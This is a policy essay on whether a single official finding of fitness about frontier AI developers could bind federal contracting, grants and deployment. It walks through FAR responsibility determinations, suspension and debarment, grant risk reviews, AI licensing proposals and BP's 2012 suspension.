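# Licensing and trustworthiness findings for frontier AI developers: can one finding bind procurement, grants and deployment?

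## What a finding of fitness is, and which decisions it could bind

Governments often have to decide whether a company is fit to do something, such as run a bank, hold a broadcasting licence, supply an army or spend public research money. A finding of fitness is an authorised body's official conclusion, under a stated test, about whether a company or one of its products is fit. A licence, by contrast, is government permission without which an activity is unlawful. An agency normally makes a finding before it grants a licence, but officials also make findings when no licence is involved, for example each time they award a contract.

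Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put their number in the United States at five to ten. Several federal bodies now judge these companies, each for its own purpose. A single finding that all of them could use would save much work, but whether that is possible depends on what each body is deciding.

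### Four decisions about one developer

Suppose a developer has finished a new model and wants to release it to the public. The developer also wants a federal contract to supply the model, a federal grant for research on it, and an agency willing to run it on government systems.

The developer itself decides whether to release a model publicly. It has to judge whether the model is safe enough for public use and whether the release makes business sense, and no federal statute requires it to get an official's approval first. Officials may examine the model before release under a voluntary arrangement that President Trump ordered in June 2026. His Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs them to determine only whether the model's cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

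The contracting officer who decides on a federal contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for such contracts. Its *9.103 Policy* allows the officer to buy only from a "responsible" company, meaning roughly one that is able and fit to perform, and requires an affirmative finding of responsibility before any award. If the information does not clearly show that the company is responsible, the officer must find it nonresponsible. Officials have drafted an overhaul of the FAR in plainer language, and both versions include the duty to make an affirmative finding, according to a side-by-side comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

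The agency that funds the research decides on the grant by asking whether the project is worth paying for and whether the applicant can manage public money. The quality of the developer's existing models may hardly matter, and a company could even deserve a grant because its models fail in ways nobody yet understands.

An official inside the agency decides whether the model may run on the agency's systems. That official weighs the security risk of this software, in this configuration, with the data that the agency holds. A signed contract does not settle the point, because buying a product and authorizing it to run are separate steps. (The word "deployment" can mean either this decision or the developer's release of a model to the public, so it needs a qualifier each time.)

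The decisions also differ in what happens when information is lacking. A contracting officer must turn a company down without clear information about it. But a developer that lacks clear information about its own model may release it anyway, since no federal law requires it to prove the model safe first. On the same limited evidence, a company could therefore lose a contract and still release its model publicly, without either outcome being a mistake.

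### Findings about companies, products and uses

Officials make findings about companies, products and uses, which is much of the difficulty with a single finding. A finding about a company concerns its honesty, competence, internal controls or ownership. A finding about a product concerns what a particular model can do and how reliably it behaves. A finding about a use concerns one model doing one job in one setting, such as answering the public's questions about tax.

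Federal contracting already distinguishes a company from its bid. Manuel's *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2014), a report for Congress, explains that responsibility belongs to the contractor, whereas price and qualifications belong to the particular bid. So a responsible company can still lose if it submits a poor bid.

A developer may have some of the qualities that make a company trustworthy and lack others. It may be candid with regulators but careless about security, or have excellent engineers and a foreign investor whose stake worries the Pentagon. An agency that funds research will care a lot about honest reporting and perhaps little about ownership, while a military buyer may care more about ownership. Anyone who issued a single verdict of "trustworthy" would have to specify which qualities it covered.

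A favourable finding about a company does not show that its next model is safe, because even an honest and competent developer can misjudge its own model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, stresses that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape detection.

A clean test of a model also doesn't show that the company is sound. Ball and Ramakrishnan described dangers that do not come from the features of any model. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret so poorly that a foreign adversary steals it, or fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety-critical systems. They also imagined a developer with two models: a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous non-public data about biological threats, and a much weaker model that has some. An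 evaluator who tested each model alone could pass both and miss the risk of the two working together.

Product findings may also stop holding when a model is run differently. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and Ball and Ramakrishnan noted that the same model does reliably better on many tasks when it has more time to reason. A test that allows the model little computation therefore doesn't show what it can do with much more. Connecting the model to other software also changes its abilities.

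Even a reliable finding about a model does not settle which uses are acceptable, because risk often depends on context. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of persuasive writing, an ordinary function of language models that can also help people spread targeted misinformation. They added that evaluators should ask whether a capability is already available elsewhere and what defences society has against it. An agency might reasonably let a model summarize published documents but deny it access to medical records, even though the model and its maker are the same in both cases.

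Ball and Ramakrishnan concluded that lawmakers should mainly regulate the company, with a smaller role for rules about models and uses. They argued that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because anyone who runs a widely used model has to keep monitoring it for new kinds of attack. Little that a drug maker does after shipping a drug can make it riskier, so regulators can assess each drug separately. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

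The comparison is a good one, but it supports a single finding less than it may seem to. Ball and Ramakrishnan were asking which companies a law should cover, and their illustrative trigger was spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Spending that much shows that a company is large, not that it is trustworthy. And if the company matters because its condition can change overnight, a finding about it can go out of date just as fast.

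### Automatic, presumptive and evidentiary effect

One body's finding can act on another body's decision with three different strengths:

- Automatic effect means that the finding settles the matter. When the Small Business Administration certifies that a small company is competent to perform a contract, the contracting officer must, under the FAR, accept that decision and award the contract.
- Presumptive effect means that the finding stands unless someone rebuts it. An agency that wants to use a cloud service presumes that the security assessment behind a FedRAMP authorization (a federal approval that many agencies can reuse) is adequate, but it may show that it needs more.
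- Evidentiary effect means that the finding is one fact to weigh. A contracting officer who finds a company nonresponsible must in many cases record this in a federal database, and other contracting officers take the entry into account.

The small-business certificate has a narrow automatic effect. It concerns one company and one contract, and both officials have to answer the same question, whether the company can do the work. Automatic effect is much harder to defend when the second official has to answer a different question.

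Assessments by private bodies have no such legal force unless a law or rule gives it to them. Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that they promised safety audits and third-party evaluations. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor paid by the company is not an official body, so its audit is not an official finding, but a contracting officer could still treat it as evidence.

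Findings of unfitness may carry over from one agency to another more easily than findings of fitness. If a company has lied to one agency, the others have reason to doubt what it tells them, whatever they are buying. Knowing that it told the truth helps them less, because they still need to know whether the product suits their purpose. Federal contracting follows a similar pattern. When an official excludes a company from contracts, the exclusion normally applies across all agencies, but a company that one contracting officer has found responsible must still satisfy the next.

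But an adverse finding can be as narrow as a favourable one. If a developer's model fails a test for use in hospitals, that does not show the developer is unfit to hold a research grant. The histories of the oil company BP, the sensor maker Hesai and the broadcaster RKO General, among others, test how far the asymmetry holds.

### Reasons for wanting one finding, and for distrusting it

Few people in government can judge a frontier model or the company behind it, and a single finding would let them work in one place. Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to direct the government's scarce regulatory resources where they are most needed, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that companies can more easily capture a regulator that knows less than they do. Separate reviews also repeat work. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) sketched an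 extension of FedRAMP to AI developers. A developer would submit a security plan, undergo an outside assessment and obtain an authorization for federal use, with tiers based on the sensitivity of the data. Agencies could then rely on one authorization instead of each starting again. Separate reviewers may also contradict one another. Ball and Ramakrishnan feared that states would measure training computation differently, so that one state's law would cover a model that another's would not.

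A single finding brings expertise together in one office, but if that office gets it wrong, every decision that rests on the finding goes wrong too, and no second office is checking. It also concentrates power. The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the voluntary review of new models had become a licence in all but name. It described how a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. That scenario is hypothetical, and the institute allowed that the administration's action against one Anthropic model may have been legitimate, but the worry applies to any president. People also disagree about who is competent to make the finding. The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, argued in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent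 it sets* that a standards body working under public agreements should lead the evaluation of models, because intelligence agencies with classified benchmarks are less transparent. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that if dangerous properties in a model triggered regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for them. They would have a stronger reason if one finding decided contracts, grants and public release together.

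### The 2023 proposal to license frontier AI

A finding tied to federal purchasing reaches only companies that want to sell to the government, and Mitch and colleagues observed that strict requirements might drive some of those away. A licensing requirement applies to everyone who carries out the licensed activity, whether or not they sell to the government. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing in 2023 as one of several ways to make developers comply with safety standards.

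Under their proposal, a developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and potentially another to develop it. To get and keep a deployment licence, it would have to show that it met safety standards, much as a drug maker must test a drug before selling it. They also considered licensing development because companies use models internally before releasing them, and thieves can steal a model during that time. A development licence might require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. As precedents, they cited experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and the federal programme that registers people who hold dangerous biological agents.

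They wrote that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also worried that rules adopted too early would become hard to change and that regulation would strengthen the leading companies.

The white paper mentions only in one sentence of a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity. This choice matters most for a single finding. A licence for an activity could attach to one model or one training run, and the developer would need another for the next. A licence for an entity would rest on a finding about the company, which a contracting officer or a grant-making agency might then try to reuse. The white paper discusses government purchasing as a separate tool for creating demand for the testing of AI systems.

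As of December 2026, no federal licence for AI developers exists. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that a robust licensing regime would almost certainly require new legislation, although conditions on federal contracts, and perhaps on grants, could partly substitute for one. Congress has not passed such legislation, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on December 4, one of which would require approval before a model's release. Export rules can already require a company to get a licence before it sends certain software abroad, but that licence is not a finding that the developer is fit to operate.

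Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for bank-style federal charters is the proposal closest to a licence for the company itself. She released it in October 2026 and has not yet introduced it as a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its right to operate, and would need approval again every ten years. The charter would not cover the company's products, so high-risk systems would need their own federal approval before release.

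## How federal contracting and grant rules judge present responsibility

Federal officials judge a company's trustworthiness at two points. A contracting officer judges it before awarding each contract. When something has gone wrong, a suspending and debarring official decides whether the government should stop dealing with the company, and can exclude it from new awards across the executive branch. Agencies that make grants review applicants separately, under their own rules. All these rules apply to AI developers as they do to other companies, though they weren't written with AI developers in mind.

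### The finding before each award

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 9* (2026), a company must meet seven general standards before a contracting officer can find it responsible. It needs:

- enough money to perform the contract, or the ability to get it
- the ability to meet the delivery schedule alongside its other business
- a satisfactory record of performance
- a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics
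- the organization, experience, controls and technical skills for the work, or the ability to get them
- the equipment and facilities, or the ability to get them
- eligibility under any other law that applies to the award.

These standards apply to every procurement contract, as Manuel noted, even if the solicitation (the agency's published request for bids) does not repeat them.

Only one of the seven standards is directly about honesty. Most of the others concern capacity, so an officer who finds a company responsible has mainly concluded that it can do the job.

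The standards leave some room for AI safety. The controls a company needs include, where appropriate, quality assurance and safety programmes for what it will supply, and a developer's model testing could count as either. An officer can also write special standards, with help from specialists, for a particular purchase or class of purchases. For instance, an agency buying a model for medical work could require bidders to have an established testing programme. The officer would have to publish that standard in the solicitation and hold every bidder to it, and it would apply only to those purchases.

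Unless a special standard calls for experience, a contracting officer may not find a company responsible or nonresponsible solely because it lacks a relevant track record, so a young developer does not fail just because it has never held a federal contract.

The officer then gathers information. For contracts above a set value, called the simplified acquisition threshold, the officer checks FAPIIS, a collection of federal records on contractors' terminated contracts, earlier findings of nonresponsibility, exclusions and settlements. Bidders for these contracts must also certify whether they have faced indictments, convictions, civil judgments or federal tax debts. The officer can also consult auditors, other contracting offices, suppliers, customers and published reports.

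If doubts remain, the officer can order a pre-award survey, in which government specialists examine the company's finances, accounting, production and quality assurance. But officers should not order one for commercial products or services unless the circumstances justify the cost. Developers sell most of their models commercially, so an officer may well judge a frontier developer on its paperwork.

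The contracting officer must presume that a company with serious recent failures on its contracts is nonresponsible, unless the causes were beyond its control or it has corrected the problems. Older problems count for less. FAPIIS can hold five years of records, and some of them, such as an expired debarment or a dispute about completely different products, may have no bearing on whether the company is responsible now.

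When a contracting officer signs a contract, the signature itself counts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation as a finding that the company is responsible "with respect to that contract". The company receives no certificate that it could show to the next agency.

An officer who is not satisfied that a company is responsible must write down the reasons. If the contract is above the threshold and the reasons concern the company's performance or integrity, the officer must also post the finding in FAPIIS within three working days, unless the company is a small business that the Small Business Administration certifies as competent. The posting normally becomes public two weeks later. A favourable finding leaves only a signature and some papers in the contract file.

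### Discretion and the limits of protest

Contracting officers have a lot of discretion in judging responsibility. The law firm Clark Hill, in *A Cautionary AI Tale for Federal Contractors* (2024), told its clients that an officer's decision is hard to overturn, however thin the basis for it may seem. A competitor who thinks the winner is untrustworthy also has little recourse, because the Government Accountability Office, which hears protests about contract awards, does not normally review a finding that the winner is responsible. There are exceptions, such as when the officer unreasonably ignored relevant information.

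In most cases, nobody outside the agency that makes a favourable finding tests it. This is tolerable when the finding covers one contract and that agency bears the consequences, but it would be much less tolerable if a regulator or another agency had to rely on the finding.

Discretion also creates a risk for companies. If one officer after another turns a company down for the same reason, it loses its government work without the notice and chance to reply that formal exclusion brings. Lawyers call this de facto debarment. Robbins and Nguyen (2025), in *Suspension And Debarment*, thought this risk had risen because recent changes to the wording of the rules put more weight on a company's duty to prove in every proposal that it is responsible. Both were debarring officials before they went into private practice.

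### Suspension and debarment

A contracting officer's decision to turn a company down affects one contract, but a suspending and debarring official can exclude the company from all new contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4*. Suspension is a temporary exclusion while an investigation or court case is pending. Debarment lasts for a fixed term and requires stronger proof.

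| | Suspension | Debarment |
|---|---|---|
| What the official needs | Adequate evidence of misconduct, and a need to act immediately | A conviction, a civil judgment, or proof that misconduct more likely than not occurred |
| When the company can reply | Within 30 days of the notice, with the suspension already in force | Within 30 days of a notice of proposed debarment |
| Usual length | Up to 12 months, or 18 if a prosecutor asks, and longer only if legal proceedings have begun | Up to three years |

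Many of the causes for debarment require a conviction or civil judgment for fraud in connection with a public contract, bribery, false statements, tax evasion or another offence that shows a lack of business integrity. An official may also debar a company without a court ruling if it seriously breached a government contract, or if a senior manager knowingly failed to tell the government about credible evidence of certain crimes connected with such a contract. A catch-all provision covers any other cause serious or compelling enough to affect the company's present responsibility.

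Suspension requires only "adequate evidence", a fairly low standard that an indictment meets. Clark Hill worried that a disgruntled employee or an unscrupulous competitor could use AI to fabricate evidence and trigger an adverse decision. The rules offer some protection, because agencies should consider how credible the information is and whether anything corroborates it, but a suspended company makes its case only after the suspension has begun.

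To debar a company, the official first sends it a notice stating the reasons and the cause. The company has 30 days to respond. A general denial is not enough, so the response must identify specific facts that contradict the notice. It must also disclose the company's affiliates, any other exclusions and any related court cases. If the company raises a genuine dispute about facts that matter, and no court has already settled them, it can appear with a lawyer, call witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. Otherwise the official decides from the written record, normally within 45 days after the record closes.

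The government must first establish a cause for debarment, and the company must then satisfy the debarring official that it is presently responsible and that debarment is unnecessary. The Federal Acquisition Regulation lists 17 factors to consider, many of which concern how the company handled the problem. They include whether it had effective controls beforehand, reported the misconduct promptly, investigated it fully and shared the results. The official also considers whether the company has paid what it owes, disciplined the people responsible and changed its procedures. Other factors are how widespread the wrongdoing was, whether the company's leaders tolerated it, and whether they now understand how serious it was. No factor is decisive, so a company with a good compliance programme can still be debarred.

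Officials may exclude a company only to protect the government, not to punish the company. So they can decline to debar a company that has plainly done wrong if it has reformed. A genuine change of ownership or management is a reason to shorten a debarment, even though it doesn't make the original offence less serious. An official who wants to extend a debarment cannot rely solely on the facts that led to it.

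In practice, the line between protection and policy is less clear. Robbins and Nguyen wrote that governments have long used debarment as a tool of public policy, and that the current administration is doing so too. They cited the Small Business Administration's suspension of ATI Government Solutions in October 2025 over an alleged fraudulent scheme to pass contract work through to others. When the agency's head announced the suspension, she also attacked the contracting programme that the company had used, linking it to diversity policies. Alleged fraud is an ordinary ground for suspension, so the announcement does not show that the decision was improper. But it illustrates how easily an official can present an exclusion as part of a political campaign, which is relevant to a frontier developer in dispute with an administration.

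### A term that the rules leave undefined

All of this depends on whether a company is presently responsible, a term the FAR does not define. The Department of Defense, the General Services Administration and NASA issue the FAR jointly. When they revised the exclusion rules, one respondent to their draft asked them to define the term. They declined in their January 2025 final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025).

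They explained briefly that the Office of Management and Budget had considered the question in a May 1987 notice about the corresponding rules for grants, and had concluded that a definition was unnecessary. They referred the suggestion to the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee, which coordinates agencies' work on exclusions, for further consideration.

There is a reasonable case for leaving "present responsibility" undefined, though a conclusion nearly forty years old is weak support for it. Nobody drafting a definition in 1987 would have thought of faked safety tests for an AI model, but an official today can act on them under the catch-all cause. The drawback is that two officials can examine the same developer and mean different things by "responsible". One may care most about whether the company admits its mistakes, and another about whether it repeats them. A licensing body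 that wanted to use such a finding would have to read the decision to learn which qualities the official had examined.

### When another body's finding counts

The exclusion rules already give weight to findings that other bodies have made, and the weight varies a good deal.

At the weaker end, an earlier decision has evidentiary effect. A debarring official considers, as one of 17 factors, whether another federal agency has excluded the company, or a state or local government has barred it, for similar conduct.

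An official finding of fact or law by a federal, state or local body counts as adequate evidence for suspension. If a state regulator formally found that a developer had lied about a security incident, a federal official could rely on that finding to suspend the company without gathering more proof. The official would still have to decide that the government needed to act immediately.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security or the Attorney General determines that a contractor is violating the employment provisions of immigration law, the contractor cannot contest that determination in the debarment proceedings. The debarring official still decides whether to debar the contractor, and debarment on this ground normally lasts one year.

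A finding can also bind agencies outright. If the Secretary of Defense determines that a university keeps military recruiters or officer-training units off its campus, several agencies, including the Department of Transportation and the CIA, must deny it contracts. They may still make small purchases and buy commercial products and services from it.

The findings with the strongest effects are on narrow questions. One such question is whether a university admits recruiters, and Congress decided in advance what should follow from the answer. Congress could do the same for AI, for example by barring developers from federal contracts if a regulator finds that they filed false incident reports. It would be much harder to attach fixed consequences to a finding that a developer was untrustworthy in general, because the agencies bound by it would not know what they were being protected from.

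### How one exclusion reaches other agencies

Exclusion is the closest thing in federal contracting to a single finding that settles many decisions. Within three working days of excluding a company, an agency must list it in SAM.gov, the government's online award system, with the cause, effect and end date of the exclusion. Contracting officers check the list after receiving bids and again immediately before making an award.

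Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a debarment, a suspension or even a proposed debarment applies throughout the executive branch. Other agencies may not invite bids from the company or give it new contracts. When several agencies have an interest in the same company, an interagency committee chooses a lead agency before any of them acts, so one official normally decides for the whole executive branch.

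An agency can still deal with an excluded company if the agency head, or in some cases a deputy, states in writing that there is a compelling reason to do so. The agency does not have to dispute the original finding if its need for the company is strong enough, and subpart 9.4 does not define "compelling." This exception could matter a lot for frontier AI because there are so few developers that an agency that had built its work around one company's model might have no alternative.

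Existing contracts may continue unless the agency head directs otherwise. But without a compelling reason, agencies may not extend them, add new work, exercise options or order more than any guaranteed minimum. A developer excluded partway through a long contract would keep supplying its model until the current term ended.

The exclusion normally covers every division of the company, but the official can limit it to particular divisions or types of product. For example, an official who found that only a developer's defence unit had behaved badly could exclude only that unit. The official can also extend the exclusion to affiliates by naming them and giving them a chance to respond.

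Under these rules, a favourable finding does not bind other agencies as an adverse one does. If one agency lifts a suspension, any other agency may still suspend the company, and any agency may debar it. Some administrative agreements, in which a company accepts conditions instead of exclusion, cover only the agency that signs them. An official at another agency who is reviewing similar conduct treats such an agreement as one more factor.

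### From contracts to grants and back

A parallel exclusion system, the Nonprocurement Common Rule (2 CFR part 180), covers grants, cooperative agreements, fellowships, loans, subsidies and similar dealings. The two systems recognize each other's exclusions for actions begun since 25 August 1995. A developer that an agency debars for fraud on a research grant therefore also loses access to new contracts, and one debarred from contracting also loses access to new grants.

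The FAR and the grant rule treat proposed debarments differently. Under the FAR, a notice of proposed debarment excludes a company as soon as an official issues it, before the company has replied. Grant-making agencies must recognize that exclusion, so the notice immediately bars the company from both contracts and grants. A notice under the grant rule bars it from neither until an official decides to debar it.

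Most commenters on this question during the 2025 revision wanted the FAR to follow the grant rule. They argued that an official who sees an urgent risk can suspend the company, and that grants serve equally important purposes and carry comparable risks. One commenter said "proposed" was a misleading word for a debarment that takes effect immediately. The three agencies replied in the Federal Register that contracts and grants have different purposes and occasionally different risks. They saw no sign that officials were overusing immediate exclusion, and noted that officials can now send a pre-notice letter, which asks a company to explain itself without excluding it.

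The critics had the better argument, because a notice of proposed debarment shuts a company out just as a suspension does, but only a suspension requires an official to conclude that the government needs immediate protection. The Chinese sensor maker Hesai later raised the question of whether the Constitution requires more process than this, though over a different government list.

### The risk review before a grant

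An applicant that no agency has excluded still has to pass a risk review, separate from the review of the project's merit, before it receives a competitive grant. The government-wide grant rules in 2 CFR part 200 direct agencies to consider the applicant's financial stability, management systems, record on earlier awards, audit results and ability to meet the terms of the grant.

The review resembles a responsibility determination, but the grant official has more choices. A contracting officer must either find a company responsible or turn it down. A grant official who has doubts can make the award with conditions, such as extra financial reports, closer monitoring, or reimbursement instead of advance payment. A developer with strong researchers but disorganized accounts could plausibly win a grant on those terms. If a single yes-or-no finding replaced the review, the official could no longer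 make conditional awards, and some good research would go unfunded.

The Office of Management and Budget proposed sweeping revisions to part 200 in May 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), so the details may change.

### An example: falsified safety results

Suppose an agency wants a model to help its staff answer the public's questions about benefits. The solicitation includes a special standard requiring bidders to have a working programme for testing accuracy. One developer's tests show that its model gives wrong advice in 9% of cases, but a manager changes the figure to 2% in the bid. A week before the award, an engineer at the company tells the agency about the change.

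The contracting officer asks the company to explain and gets an evasive answer. The officer finds the company nonresponsible because it no longer has a satisfactory record of integrity, and posts the finding in FAPIIS. So far the company has lost one contract. The officer also refers the matter to the agency's suspending and debarring official, who can exclude it from other contracts.

The official could begin with a pre-notice letter. If the risk looked urgent, the official could suspend the company immediately, since the engineer's account and the original test logs would probably be adequate evidence of a false statement made to win a contract. Debarment would take more care, because no court has convicted the company and it cannot have breached a contract it never won. The official would have to use the catch-all cause and show that the falsification more likely than not happened.

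If the official issues a notice of proposed debarment, the company appears in SAM.gov within three working days, and agencies across the executive branch stop giving it new contracts and grants. The company has 30 days to respond. If it admits that the manager changed the figure but says its directors knew nothing, there is no hearing with witnesses, because it has not disputed the main facts. The directors' ignorance does not clear the company, because the official may attribute an employee's misconduct to the employer when the employee was doing the employer's work.

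The outcome now depends on what the company has done since. If it has fired the manager, given the agency its full test records and put an independent team in charge of reporting results, the official could accept an administrative agreement, perhaps with an outside monitor who checks the company's test reports for the next few years. The agency would have to post the agreement, and the exclusion would end. A debarment of up to three years would be more likely if the directors had treated the matter as trivial, or if the official had found that other teams also altered results. The company could also agree to a voluntary exclusion, which applies across the government like any other exclusion.

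If the developer had won the contract before anyone found out, its senior managers would also have had a duty to tell the government about any credible evidence of fraud they learned of. That duty lasts until three years after the final payment, and knowingly failing to meet it is a separate cause for debarment.

The official's finding is that the company lied about its model's error rate, and the lie would have mattered just as much if the true rate had been 3% instead of 9%. The official never decides whether a 9% error rate is acceptable. Once the company has shown that it is presently responsible, it may bid again with the same model if it reports the error rate honestly. The agency's evaluators then judge whether the model is good enough.

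### Dealings that the rules do not reach

The developer in the example could have released its model to the public on the day its name appeared in SAM.gov. Exclusion limits what the federal government buys and funds, and has no effect on sales to anyone else.

An excluded developer's products might still reach government agencies through other contractors. A federal contractor may not give an excluded company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items from that ban. A model that a developer sells unchanged to the public might well qualify, although paid access to a model over the internet may count as a service instead. If it did qualify, a large contractor could build the excluded company's model into a system for an agency that was not allowed to buy the model directly. Officials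 might accept that if they were worried about the developer's honesty, but probably not if they were worried about the model itself. This is one reason the government has separate rules for supply-chain risks, including those it used against Anthropic in 2026.

Other-transaction agreements are a further gap. The Pentagon and some other agencies can use them, mainly for research and prototypes, and the Pentagon has done so with AI companies. Because the FAR does not cover these agreements, an official can sign one without making the responsibility finding that Part 9 requires.

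Whether exclusions reach other-transaction agreements is less clear. During the 2025 revision, one respondent asked for wording on how the exclusion rules apply to these agreements and to grants. The three agencies answered in the Federal Register that this was outside the scope of the rule, since the FAR covers neither. The FAR's description of the grant-side rule does not mention other-transaction agreements among the dealings it covers, but it gives only examples, so the omission does not settle the question. An official can still look a company up in SAM.gov before signing, but the rules are vaguest about these agreements, which matter a good deal to frontier developers.

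### The rewriting of Part 9

The government is rewriting the whole FAR, and two versions of Part 9 are in circulation. The official notice *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025) records that the FAR Council, which oversees the regulation, posted an interim version of Part 9 on 21 August 2025. Agencies can adopt interim texts as temporary departures from the published rules, and nearly all have done so, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA) has told its contracting staff to follow the interim Part 9 instead of the published one.

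The permanent version is still a proposal. The FAR Council published it on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October. Wiley's tracking page, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), lists two of the three planned sets of proposed rules and no final rule.

*FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (Wiley, 2026) describes the proposed revisions to the interim text of Part 9 as relatively modest. The proposal restores the presumption against companies with serious recent failures, which the interim text had softened, and lets them overcome it through "meaningful" corrective action. It also drops a statement that most FAPIIS records will be public, presumably because the government has discontinued FAPIIS as a separate database.

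The interim wording that worried Robbins and Nguyen mostly changes the emphasis, since the older text already puts the burden on the company. The new emphasis can still affect how officers behave, so a developer that had relied on its reputation would be wise to document its controls.

One substantive proposed addition would let officials suspend or debar a company for breaking a new contract clause on what the administration calls DEI discrimination, meaning discrimination through diversity programmes. The existing causes for suspension or debarment mostly concern dishonesty, poor performance and breaches of specific laws. The proposal shows that an administration can add a cause that reflects its own priorities, and a later one could do the same for breaches of AI safety commitments.

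### How often agencies exclude companies

Agencies have been using these powers less. Robbins and Nguyen, who analyse the SAM.gov exclusions of a group of contracting agencies each year, called the level for the fiscal year ending in September 2025 "shockingly low". They suggested possible causes including staff cuts and the strain of the pandemic. Contractors may also be behaving better.

SAM.gov data show how many companies and people agencies excluded, while the interagency committee's reports to Congress count actions, so a company that an agency suspends, proposes for debarment and then debars within one year appears three times in the reports. The reports also run late. When Robbins and Nguyen wrote in November 2025, the latest covered fiscal year 2023. Exclusions by the Department of Homeland Security, which Robbins and Nguyen leave out of their main count, have risen slightly since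 fiscal year 2023, so the decline is not universal.

Part of the decline may reflect a change in method. Officials now often talk to companies before issuing any notice, and companies improve their compliance programmes to avoid exclusion. Robbins and Nguyen worried that this success could lead people to ask why contracting officers, who already judge responsibility before every award, could not do the whole job if officials mostly review companies without excluding them. They thought leaving it to contracting officers would be a mistake, because a debarring official speaks for the entire executive branch and can press a large company to change in ways that an officer with one contract cannot. That seems right, and it applies directly to frontier developers, whose controls over testing and security affect every agency that uses their models.

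Far more of the excluded American companies are small than large. The figures do not show whether large companies behave better or just have better lawyers and earlier warning. A frontier developer at risk of exclusion would probably receive a letter and a chance to negotiate first, though BP was excluded in 2012 despite its size.

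## BP, 2012 to 2014: one agency's finding applied across government

On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosions killed 11 workers, and more than 200 million gallons of oil escaped into the sea. In November 2012 the BP subsidiary responsible agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter, obstruction of Congress and two environmental misdemeanours. Thirteen days later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended BP. PBS reported that for 16 months the company could not lease more offshore tracts or renew its fuel contracts with the military.

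### One finding, many agencies

The EPA acted for the whole executive branch because it was the lead agency for the case. Its announcement, *BP Temporarily Suspended from New Contracts with the Federal Government* (2012), attributed the suspension to BP's "lack of business integrity", as shown by the criminal charges. The suspension barred the parent company and about twenty affiliates from new contracts, grants and similar dealings until BP could show that it met federal business standards. It did not affect existing agreements.

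Most of the agencies that had to comply with the EPA's finding had no part in the spill. The Pentagon, for example, bought BP's jet fuel, and the Bureau of Prisons bought its natural gas. The finding concerned BP's conduct, so it applied regardless of the quality of the fuel.

Contracting officers had been reaching the opposite conclusion for the two and a half years since the blowout, because every contract they awarded BP implied that it was a responsible contractor. In July 2010 the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys fuel for the armed forces, told CNNMoney (2010) that BP was eligible because no suspension or debarment was in effect. In May 2012 the same agency awarded a BP company a fuel contract worth up to $782 million, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts* (2012). The buyers seem to have left the broader question of BP's integrity to others.

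The suspension also overrode officials who knew more about drilling than the EPA did. The UK Government's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2013), filed in support of BP, reported, citing BP's own filing, that the director of the Interior Department's offshore safety bureau had placed the company "in close to the top crew" on safety. ProPublica reported that on the day of the suspension, the head of Interior's leasing bureau called BP's efforts "genuine and sincere", yet his department could not grant it a lease. The two views are compatible, since the EPA was weighing a decade of conduct and the safety bureau was comparing operators' records, but the leasing decision now followed the EPA's view.

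### Suspension and disqualification

BP lost its eligibility in two ways, through a suspension and a disqualification. An EPA official had discretion over whether to impose the suspension and which BP companies to include. The disqualification followed automatically from a conviction under the Clean Water Act. That law forbids agencies to award a convicted company any contract that it would perform at the facility where the violation occurred, until the EPA certifies that the company has corrected the cause.

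The EPA issued the disqualification on 1 February 2013, three days after the court convicted the subsidiary. It followed automatically from a single misdemeanour count of water pollution, not from the eleven manslaughter counts.

The EPA had already disqualified BP's Prudhoe Bay facility in Alaska in 2008, after a conviction over oil spills, and its Texas City refinery in 2009, after a conviction under the Clean Air Act over an explosion that killed 15 workers. Each bar applied only to the facility named. ProPublica (2010) reported that after Texas City, the company as a whole "proceeded unhindered".

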